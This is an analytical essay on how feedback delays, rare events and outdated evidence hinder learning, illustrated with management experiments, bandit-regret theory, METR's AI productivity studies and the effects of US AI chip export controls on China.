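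Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, 30 on production and 10 on maintenance, and makes one unit per production hour. It then moves all its maintenance hours to production, and productivity falls by 5% a month from the second month. Weekly output rises from 30 units to 40 and stays above 30 for six months. Total output falls below what the team would have made with maintenance only in the thirteenth month, when it is making fewer than 22 units a week.

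A manager who reviewed the change after six months would call it a success. Going back would also be unattractive, because if the team restored its ten hours of maintenance in the seventh month, weekly output would immediately drop from about 29 units to 22, and any recovery would come later.

The trap can also mislead managers about their staff. A manager who sees low output may blame the process or the workers, and people tend to blame the workers. If the manager pressures them, they cut back on maintenance and output rises, which makes it look as if they had been slacking. When output later falls, the manager has a reason to apply more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error, because acting on the mistaken explanation produces evidence that seems to support it.

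These ideas came from 64 interviews about two improvement programmes in the electronics division of an American carmaker. One programme cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other tried to improve product development and missed most of its goals, even though the same executive led both programmes and the second followed standard advice more closely.

Repenning and Sterman think the delay between investing in improvement and seeing its rewards contributed a lot to such outcomes. In the factory programme, production time at the pilot plant fell by more than half in the first year, so people soon had a reason to continue. The programme also shortened other feedback delays. Before the programme, half-finished parts piled up between machines, so a machine could make many defective ones before anyone further down the line noticed. Still, two programmes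 chosen because one had succeeded and the other had failed cannot show how much of the difference came from delay.

An AI company could fall into the same trap by moving staff from safety testing to product development. It would release products sooner, and it might even record fewer problems for a while because fewer people would be looking for them.

### Lessons from luck

In the capability trap, the action does cause the early improvement. People can also learn from outcomes they had little to do with. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where the experience of learning is compelling but people misunderstand how their actions relate to the results.

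This is especially likely when success hardly depends on what people do. In very bad times, every routine seems to fail. In very good times, almost any routine seems to work, so an organisation becomes attached to whatever it is doing. For example, if a certain kind of AI disaster would be rare under any rules, years will usually pass without one after a rule against it is adopted. The rule's supporters will then have a record of success that a useless rule would also have had.

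Changing targets can have a similar effect. If a target always moves quickly to the current level of performance, meeting it becomes almost a matter of chance. A regulator that aims for fewer incidents each year than the year before may succeed or fail mostly through luck, and then praise or drop its newest policy because of the result.

*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* found that American banks' mergers tended to perform worse when managers thought their previous acquisitions had been more successful. This relationship was stronger among managers with more experience, but weaker where that experience was more varied and where banks had systematically written down what they had learned. The data are correlational, so other explanations are possible. Still, mergers are similar to major laws in that both are rare and complex, and people can argue for years about whether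 they worked.

Failure is open to interpretation too. Levitt and March note that supporters of a policy tend to think it failed because nobody pursued it vigorously enough, while opponents think the policy was wrong. An ambiguous result can therefore leave both sides more certain.

### Three different errors

These experiments and case studies reveal three errors with different causes:

| Error | What people do | Evidence | How to recognise it |
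|---|---|---|---|
| Over-correcting | Act again before earlier actions have taken effect | Beer game | Swings continue although outside conditions are steady |
| Favouring quick results | Choose what pays off early over what pays off more | Service-firm experiment, capability trap | A longer period of measurement reverses the ranking of the options |
| Keeping one's prior view | Hold to an initial belief that the results don't support | Managers in the service-firm experiment | People with different initial beliefs read the same results differently |

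The same person can over-correct and keep a prior view. Players in the beer game, for example, changed their orders drastically while still blaming customers for the swings.

Suppose a regulator requires safety tests for AI products, and incident reports keep rising for a year. If the regulator adds more tests before the first set has taken effect, it may be over-correcting. If it replaces the tests with fines for late paperwork because fines produce visible results within months, it may be favouring quick results. If its officials insist that the tests are working, and would have said so whatever the reports showed, they are keeping their prior view. But each response could also be right. The first tests might be plainly too weak even when fully in force, the paperwork might matter, or the reports might be rising only because more people use AI.

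The errors also call for different advice. Telling the regulator to wait for more results would reduce over-correction and might give a slow policy time to work, but it would also give officials another reason not to reconsider a mistaken belief. Telling the regulator to respond quickly to each new result would make bad news harder to ignore, but it would also increase over-correction and the tendency to favour whatever shows results first.

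## What does delay cost a learner who reasons well?

Delay would still hurt a learner who made none of these three errors. Corrections based on old figures can overshoot, learning takes longer, rare events take years to count, and evidence can go out of date before anyone uses it.

### Correcting an old error

Suppose a safety agency is short of 100 inspectors. Its staffing figures are two years old, and it hires or dismisses people in proportion to the shortage they show. If x is the shortage, d the delay, and k the share of the reported shortage that the agency corrects per year, then

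dx/dt = −k·x(t − d)

Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes how the outcome depends on k multiplied by d. If kd is at most 1/e, about 0.37, the shortage shrinks smoothly to zero. If kd is between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, the agency swings between too few inspectors and too many, but the swings die away. Above π/2, the swings keep growing.

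| Year | k = 1 (kd = 2) | k = 0.5 (kd = 1) | k = 0.18 (kd = 1/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 short | 100 short | 100 short |
| 2 | 100 too many | right number | 63 short |
| 4 | 100 too many | 50 too many | 33 short |
| 6 | 167 short | 17 too many | 16 short |
| 8 | 100 short | 21 short | 7 short |
| 10 | 260 too many | 16 short | 3 short |

With k = 1, the agency hires 100 inspectors in the first year, which ends the shortage. The figures still show a shortage of 100, so it hires another 100 in the second year. The surplus reaches 150 in year 3, when the figures first show that the shortage is over. Halving k makes the swings shrink. To avoid overshooting, the agency can correct at most 18% of the reported shortage per year, and a third of the shortage remains after four years.

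Both limits come from trying solutions of the form x = e^(zt), which fit the equation if z = −k·e^(−zd). A smooth decline needs a real, negative z. Writing s for −zd gives kd = s·e^(−s), which is at most 1/e. Steady swings need an imaginary z, which first becomes possible when kd = π/2. Each full swing then lasts four times as long as the delay.

The shop manager who ignored the supply line was in the same position, but ordered weekly. A similar calculation shows that the shop's swings grow if the manager corrects more than about 45% of the shortfall each week, and this manager corrected all of it. The average beer-game player corrected 26%, so the swings would have died out if that player had run the shop.

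Among delays with the same average, a fixed delay is the worst case. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) proves that if the swings die away when every figure is exactly two years old, they also die away when the figures' ages vary around an average of two years. This fits the T-shirt experiment, in which a long delay did less damage when part of the effect came early.

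A little current information also helps. According to a formula in the same paper, if the agency with k = 1 bases a fifth of its reaction on up-to-date figures and the rest on two-year-old ones, its swings will die away. If it bases half its reaction on up-to-date figures, the swings won't grow, however long the delay.

A careful agency could avoid the problem by counting the inspectors it has hired since the date of the figures, so that it hires 100 and stops. This works because the agency knows exactly how hiring an inspector affects the number of inspectors. Regulators seldom know how much a pending safety rule will reduce harm, which is what they are waiting to find out. They can rely on an estimate, which may be wrong, or make small changes in response to the figures and accept slow progress. Either way, they cannot respond to a new problem until the first information about it arrives.

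### Learning from late results

The agency at least knew how many inspectors it wanted. A learner who has to find out which of several options is best faces a different kind of loss, which computer scientists call regret. It is the reward the best single option would have earned, minus the reward the learner earned while finding out.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay can add to regret. The answer depends on whether the options stay the same. If each option's rewards vary randomly around a fixed average, then

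regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ·Gᵢ

where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one, on average, and Gᵢ is the expected value of the largest number of its results outstanding at any one time.

Suppose a laboratory compares two safety techniques, one that works in 60% of trials and one that works in 50%, and each result arrives 50 trials late. At most 50 results are outstanding at any time, so the delay adds at most 0.1 × 50 = 5 failures, however many trials the laboratory runs.

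Delay can increase regret much more if the rewards can change in any way, including in response to what the learner does. Joulani and colleagues' method rotates through several copies of an ordinary learning program, so that each copy gets the result of its last choice before choosing again. A delay of 50 rounds requires 51 copies, and each copy learns from only one round in 51. Without delay, regret in such problems typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds. With this delay, the guaranteed limit on regret is √51 times as high, or about seven times.

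That is an upper limit, and a better method might reduce the loss. Joulani and colleagues proved that the multiplied loss is unavoidable, but their proof covers only learners who also see what the other options would have earned.

Testing techniques on a fixed model is close to the first case, while regulating companies that adapt to the rules is closer to the second. Regulators also make far fewer decisions. Losing an extra 50 rounds to delay hardly matters over 100,000 rounds, but someone who makes only 50 decisions will have made all of them before the first result arrives.

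### Results that nobody can trace

Joulani and colleagues assumed that every late result comes with a label showing which action caused it, but a fall in AI incidents doesn't come with one. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner who sees only the total reward arriving in each round, which may come from many earlier actions.

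Surprisingly, this need not be much worse. With K options, T rounds and an average delay of E[τ], both limits on regret have roughly the same form, up to constant factors:

| Late results | Limit on regret |
|---|---|
| Labelled with the action | √(KT log T) + K·E[τ] |
| Unlabelled totals | √(KT log K) + K·E[τ] |

The second limit holds if the learner knows the average delay and a maximum delay that is not too long. If it knows only the average, the delay term grows by a factor of log T.

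The learner stays with one option for so long that most of the rewards arriving must belong to it. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and the average delay is 50 rounds. Rewards that arrive late from the previous option, or after the next one has begun, change the expected total by at most 50. That could shift the average by as much as 0.5 over 100 rounds, which would hide the difference between the two safety techniques, but by at most 0.05 over 1,000 rounds.

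A learner loses a lot by staying with a bad option for a long time, and the formulas leave out constant factors that can be large. Pike-Burke and colleagues tested their method on two options with success rates of 50% and 60%. In one test, where the delays varied widely around an average of 50 rounds, a version of the method took nearly 250,000 rounds to discard the worse option.

AI developers often update their models too quickly for this method to work. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times in about a year, so no version was in use long enough for anyone to trace a slow harm to it. Keeping each version for several years would solve this, but would also keep any harmful version in use for longer.

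### Misjudging the delay

The method for untraceable results also requires knowing roughly how long the delay is. Suppose a team alternates each month between technique A, which prevents ten failures, and technique B, which prevents six. Each result arrives one month late, but the team thinks it's immediate. The team will credit A's ten to B and B's six to A, conclude that B is better, and become more certain of this as it collects more data.

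Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated managers dividing resources among several activities, using four methods of learning that ranged from simple to highly sophisticated. With all four methods, the managers reliably found the best division when they knew the delays. When they misjudged the delays, they learned considerably more slowly, and many either kept changing the division or settled on a worse one.

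In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, an earlier version of the study, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman made the task as easy as they could apart from the delay. There was one best division among three activities, it never changed, and moving towards it always improved the payoff in the long run. The most important activity took up to 16 periods to have an effect, but the managers believed it acted immediately.

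A manager who picked a division at random and never changed it earned 74.5% of the maximum on average. As the delay grew, all four learning methods did worse than that, including one that was given the exact form of the payoff formula and had only to estimate its numbers. Many managers also found that every small change they tried seemed to make things worse, so they concluded that they had reached the best division and stopped experimenting.

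The researchers then varied the settings in 3,000 further simulations. Each period of error in the assumed delay lowered the final payoff by about 2.6 percentage points for the most sophisticated method and 0.7 for the simplest. The sophisticated method may just have had more to lose, since it performed better overall, but its sophistication did not protect it from the effects of misjudging the delay.

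A perfect reasoner would question that assumption too. The simulated managers could not, which limits what the study shows about the best possible learner. But Rahmandad and colleagues point out that estimating a delay takes a lot of data, and economists needed decades to agree on the delays in capital investment. People may disagree about whether an AI harm should appear after six months or six years, and a first year without it is much more reassuring if the expected delay is six months.

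### When results depend on a series of actions

In the regret calculations, each reward came from one action. Delay harms learning far more when a reward depends on a series of actions, as when a company must invest for several periods before it earns anything.

Rahmandad's *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* simulates organisations that choose one of three actions each period. With a delay of K periods, the best strategy is to take the first action K times in a row and then the third. The first action earns nothing by itself but makes the later payoff possible.

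An organisation in this position has to learn the value of each action after every possible recent history. With three actions and a delay of four periods, there are 3⁴ = 81 histories and 243 combinations of history and next action. Each extra period of delay triples both numbers. The time organisations took to settle into a routine grew almost as fast, by a factor of about 2.6 for each extra period of delay, from roughly 28 periods with a delay of one to about 3,500 with a delay of six.

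Most of those routines were not the best strategy. Even after Rahmandad tuned the learning settings separately for each delay, the share of organisations that found it fell from 76% with a delay of one period to about 1% with a delay of six.

More experimentation solved much of this problem. When organisations spent the first 60% of their time trying known actions at random, 84% found the best strategy even with a delay of six. But those simulations lasted 24,000 periods, which would be 2,000 years if each period were a month. With a delay of four, organisations that started with correct beliefs settled in 343 periods instead of about 1,700. A good theory of how a policy works is therefore especially valuable when results are slow.

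### Counting rare events

Learning can also be slow when the events that matter are rare, even if results arrive immediately. Suppose a country has four serious AI incidents a year, and a new rule cuts the true rate to two. How long would it take to detect the improvement?

If the incidents happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about ½, whatever the rate, which makes the calculation simple. Let n be the years of data before the rule, and assume the same number after it. The expected difference between the two square roots is

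√(4n) − √(2n) ≈ 0.586√n

and the standard deviation of that difference is √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.707. Researchers often want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm. In a two-sided test, the expected difference then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations:

0.586√n = 2.80 × 0.707, so n ≈ 11.4

The regulator needs more than 11 years of data from before the rule and the same amount from after it, or almost 23 years in total. It should expect about 46 incidents before the rule and 23 after. Another approximation, based on how the incidents divide between the two periods, gives the same answer.

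| Incidents per year before | Incidents per year after | Years of data needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 55 |
| 4 | 2 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 20 | 1.1 |

The early results could easily mislead the regulator. Even though the rule has halved the risk, there is a 27% chance that the count will be no lower in the year after the rule than in the year before, including a 15% chance that it will be higher.

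The calculation is optimistic in some ways. Incidents may come in clusters, for example when many companies use the same faulty model. If clustering doubles the variance of the counts, the regulator needs twice as many years of data. Any delay before the rule takes effect adds to the wait. The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes for 23 years, which is very unlikely in AI.

A regulator, however, doesn't have to apply a researcher's standard of proof. Accepting a one-in-five chance of calling a useless rule helpful, and testing only for a fall in incidents, would cut the wait to about four years on each side. Including less serious incidents could also save time by providing ten times as many events to count, as in the last row of the table. Better incident reporting could provide those counts, but they would help only if the rule affected minor and serious incidents similarly.

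### Evidence that goes out of date

A learner who waits for good evidence may find that it is out of date by the time it arrives. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it studied how AI tools affect experienced open-source developers.

In METR's first study, a randomised trial, developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. In data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Willison's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* quotes the abstract, which describes the slowdown as surprising.

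Randomisation made this unusually good evidence about the tools of early 2025. But during that year, more developers took up agentic tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer pieces of work themselves. METR started a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
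|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers, second study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second study suggests that AI had begun to save time, but both of its intervals are consistent with no effect. In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR's researchers also called the data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers refused to take part rather than work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

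Among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Time records were also unreliable, because some developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running.

Holding back tasks can make a study understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to half of them and cuts the other half to two hours, so the average falls from ten hours to six, a saving of 40%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 27%.

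Now suppose AI improves and cuts those tasks to one hour. The true saving rises to 45%, but the improvement also makes the developer even less willing to do the tasks by hand. The developer holds back four-fifths of them from the study, so the measured saving falls to 15%.

Some evidence suggests that the real study missed tasks of this kind. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers were more likely to hold back such tasks, the overall figure is too low. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

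Someone who quoted the 19% slowdown in early 2026 would therefore have reported the study accurately, but the figure probably no longer applied to current tools. A careful reader could allow for progress since the study, but would have to guess how much. Rahmandad's simulated organisations faced a harder version of this problem. When the payoffs changed halfway through, they did worse than before because they still judged actions by what they had learned under the old payoffs. Encouraging them to experiment again made almost no difference.

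Evidence goes out of date faster when the technology changes faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A study that takes a year to run and publish will therefore describe models that developers have since improved on. Some of its findings may still hold, but readers can't assume that they do.

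METR has since tried a design that avoids some of these problems. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants worked on the same task, speeding up a program that trains AI models, and had eight hours of active working time. METR randomly gave them either a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

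The pilot did not require anyone to work without AI or let anyone choose which tasks to submit. But it measures only the gain from one model to another on a single task, not how much faster people are with AI than without it. As the tools improve, fewer people may be willing to help measure that difference.

Data from ordinary work can sometimes replace an experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing firms that had adopted them with firms that had not yet done so. AI raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise proportionally. With AI agents, code reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. Task time, which METR had measured, is therefore an imperfect proxy for what a firm produces. This method also stops working once every firm uses AI, because no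 comparison group is left.

With faster access to current data, researchers could still be unsure how to interpret it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain how to put it together.

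## What have regulators been able to learn from AI policy so far?

Few AI policies are old enough to have measurable results. US controls on exports of AI chips to China, which date from October 2022, are among the oldest. Analysts also regularly measure China's computing power and the quality of its AI models, which the controls are meant to affect. Yet after four years, people still disagree about whether the controls have slowed China's AI development or sped it up.

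### Four years of chip controls

Training and running advanced AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. US export controls on these chips are meant to limit Chinese developers' computing power, usually called compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. The dates below come mostly from RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

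| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls; Nvidia designs the H800 to comply with them |
| October 2023 | Revised rules ban the H800, but allow the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales |
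| May 2025 | The administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The administration says it will license H20 sales |
| January 2026 | It eases licensing for the H200, a much more powerful chip |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers remote access to chips; Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |

Regulators found the first mistake quickly. The 2022 rules restricted chips that were fast at both computing and exchanging data with other chips. The H800 was slower only at exchanging data, so Nvidia could sell it legally, and RAND considers it equal in performance to the banned H100. According to RAND, the Commerce Department realised this within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. The detection delay was therefore about one month and the decision delay about eleven, and Chinese companies could keep buying H800s in the meantime.

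News of the planned memory controls got out in July 2024, five months before the rule, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. Anyone who looked only at imports in those months would have thought the policy was increasing the trade it was supposed to stop.

The decision to allow H200 sales to China has had little chance to show any effect. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted imports because it wants to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Most of the H200s had not arrived, so a good Chinese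 model released in 2026 is weak evidence about the decision.

### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for $5.6 million, far less than people thought such a model cost. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and charged 4% of the price of OpenAI's comparable o1. On 27 January the NASDAQ share index fell more than 3%.

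Two days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Engineers with unlimited chips have little reason to use them efficiently, but DeepSeek's engineers had to. When China eventually makes its own leading chips, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods. Brookings acknowledged that the argument depended on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate.

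RAND's analysts replied a week later that the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began, and said it had trained V3 on H800s, which were legal until October 2023. The analysts also doubted that scarcity helps innovation overall, because a company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. If scarcity were an advantage, they argued, start-ups with little compute would be leading the field. DeepSeek's founder had called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint.

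RAND also said that DeepSeek's low costs were in line with existing trends, which is possible to check roughly. By its figures, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, and hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years. RAND compares V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. Over that time, the two trends would cut the cost by a factor of

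2^(21/8) × 2^(21/24) ≈ 11

V3's $5.6 million is therefore in line with the trends if GPT-4 cost about $63 million to train. Public estimates for GPT-4 range from about $40 million to more than $100 million, so most or all of the saving could have happened even if scarcity had no special effect. But V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, so the trends don't explain all of its efficiency, and scarcity could explain the rest, as Brookings argues.

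The two organisations both said that smugglers were getting controlled chips into China, and both were concerned about Chinese companies using chips in other countries. They disagreed about what would have happened if the controls had been better or had not existed.

### Chips: more from Huawei, but a smaller share of Nvidia's output

Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly, as Brookings' reading implies they should. They have also fallen further behind Nvidia. RAND's reading implies this, because other US controls deny them the best manufacturing equipment.

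Before the US controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By 2025 it had 55% of China's AI chip market, counted in cards shipped, and Chinese companies had 41%, according to IDC figures reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The article attributes the change to both the US controls and Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

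The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Huawei with Nvidia instead. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output of computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster and improving its chips more. The council called these assumptions very aggressive, since the 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate. IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025. The council was right to allow for output well above the public estimates, and its conclusion still holds.

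Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, even after counting stockpiled and smuggled supplies. This is some of the best evidence that a control has had its intended effect, because the part Huawei lacks is one the United States restricted. Chinese AI models are not necessarily worse as a result, since developers can get compute elsewhere.

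### Compute from abroad

American developers still have far more compute than Chinese ones. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

But Chinese companies can use chips without owning them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). If the forecast is about right, the controls would not have blocked more than a third of the supply. Chinese success under such controls is therefore weak evidence of what stricter enforcement would achieve.

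One weakness of this defence is that supporters of a policy can always blame disappointing results on half-hearted enforcement, as Levitt and March observed of organisations generally. RAND did not say how much time or enforcement the controls would need before a lack of results should count against them. More than three years have passed since the H800 ban, so the argument that the controls need more time is weaker than it was in early 2025.

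### Models: two months behind or eight?

If scarcity were speeding up China's progress, Chinese models should be closing the gap with American ones. RAND expected the controls to help "maintain or increase" the American lead, so either a steady or a widening gap would fit its prediction.

Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI capability, shows that every leading model from 2023 to late 2025 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). The tests that DeepSeek chose to report implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some were not public, so developers could not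 have trained on those. This makes its estimate more trustworthy, but as a US government body, CAISI also has an interest in the answer.

The same month, Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7%, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) described as near parity. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison is not strictly between countries.

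| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, Chinese and American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's choice of tests for V4 | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Stanford's AI Index | 2026 | 2.7% in performance |
| Epoch AI's index, open-weight and closed models | Early 2026 | 4 months on average |

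The same argument arose again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that the model had beaten the best American ones in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). A week later, British and American government testers found it far behind in hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Both reports could be correct, because K3 may be better at building websites than at hacking.

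Some evidence suggests the gap is narrowing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an earlier British estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. But better use of scarce chips is only one possible reason. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If distillation explains the gain, Chinese developers may be using American models to make up for the chips they lack, and the gap between models is a poor measure of the effect of the chip controls.

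### How large an effect would be visible?

Gaps measured in months also make large differences in compute look small. Suppose leading developers increase their compute fourfold each year, while algorithms keep improving at the rate RAND gives, which is about 2.8-fold a year. Together these make a developer's effective compute grow about 11-fold a year. If Chinese developers always have 1/r of the compute that American developers have, and nothing else differs, their lag in months is

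lag = 12 × ln r / ln 11.3

| American advantage in compute (r) | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.4 months |
| 5 times | 8.0 months |
| 10 times | 11.4 months |
| 20 times | 14.8 months |

Suppose the controls had cut Chinese compute by 80%, raising the American advantage from two times to ten. That would be a huge success, yet it would lengthen the lag by only eight months. In April 2026, the choice of tests alone changed the estimated lag of a single model by six months. The usual measure is therefore barely precise enough to detect even a very effective policy, and it could easily miss a moderately effective one.

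Nor does anyone know what the gap would have been without the controls. If it would have been three months, the observed gap of seven or eight months means the controls have held China back, but if it would have been a year, they have backfired. A comparison with the period before the controls might help, but Epoch AI's finding covers only the years since 2023, and hardly anyone was comparing American and Chinese chatbots before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. There is also no similar country without US controls to compare with China.

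### Did the disputants make the laboratory errors?

Washington's reversals on chip exports were not responses to feedback on whether the controls were working. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, then allowed a stronger chip, the H200, in January 2026 and tightened the rules again in November. Of the three errors from the laboratory (over-correcting, favouring quick results and keeping one's prior view), this pattern most resembles over-correcting, but the causes were different. Players in the beer game caused the swings by reacting to shortages that their earlier orders would have fixed. AsiaOne traces the H200 decision to a summit between the American and Chinese presidents and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Straits Times connects the November rule with the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and a controversy over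 Huang.

People who concluded in January 2025 that the controls had failed did neglect a delay. They were judging the controls by DeepSeek's model, which was trained on chips bought before the relevant bans, and so they mistook an unfinished response for a failed one. But Brookings' argument does not depend on this mistake, because scarcity could already have changed how engineers worked before the controls had most of their effect on chip supplies.

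Favouring quick results might explain some of the support for selling chips. Sales bring in money within months, and the H200 arrangement also gave the US government a 25% tariff on the chips, while any harm to national security would come later and be hard to trace. But a person can understand the delay and still prefer the money. The politicians and companies may disagree about what "better" means, which is different from the laboratory error of failing to learn which option is better.

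The third error is harder to separate from sound reasoning. Brookings and RAND read the same event in opposite ways, as people with different initial beliefs would. Evidence that fits both views should leave both largely unchanged. Keeping a prior view becomes an error when later results go against it, but neither side had said which results would count against its view. For instance, RAND's analysts could have named a date by which the gap should widen, and Brookings could have named a measure of efficiency on which Chinese developers should pull ahead.

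CAISI's data come close to such a measure. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across all seven. This mildly supports Brookings's argument, but CAISI compared prices, which also depend on how much profit each company is willing to give up.

### Interests

Many people in this debate gain or lose from the policy. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) cites a Reuters review that found President Trump owned between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia shares. The White House said outside institutions manage the investments independently. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official who oversees BIS pressed staff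 to approve H200 sales faster.

The analysts have financial ties too. Brookings disclosed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft donate to it, but said donations had not influenced the article. RAND does much of its work for the US government. These ties are no reason to reject either argument, since both include evidence that readers can check. Interests are more useful for explaining why the policy kept changing without new evidence about its effects, and why better measurement alone might not have settled it.

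It matters a lot to a regulator whether an argument comes from misunderstanding or self-interest. Someone who has overlooked a delay may change their mind after seeing a graph of chips already delivered, but a company that earns billions from exports has a reason to keep arguing whatever the graph shows.

### What the regulators did learn

Officials have learned much more about how companies get around export controls on chips than about what the controls achieve. They learned from Nvidia's H800 that when a rule covers only chips that exceed two limits, a designer can comply by reducing one feature and keeping the other. Officials can find such gaps by looking at what companies sell and where chips go, but to measure the controls' effect they would need to know how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

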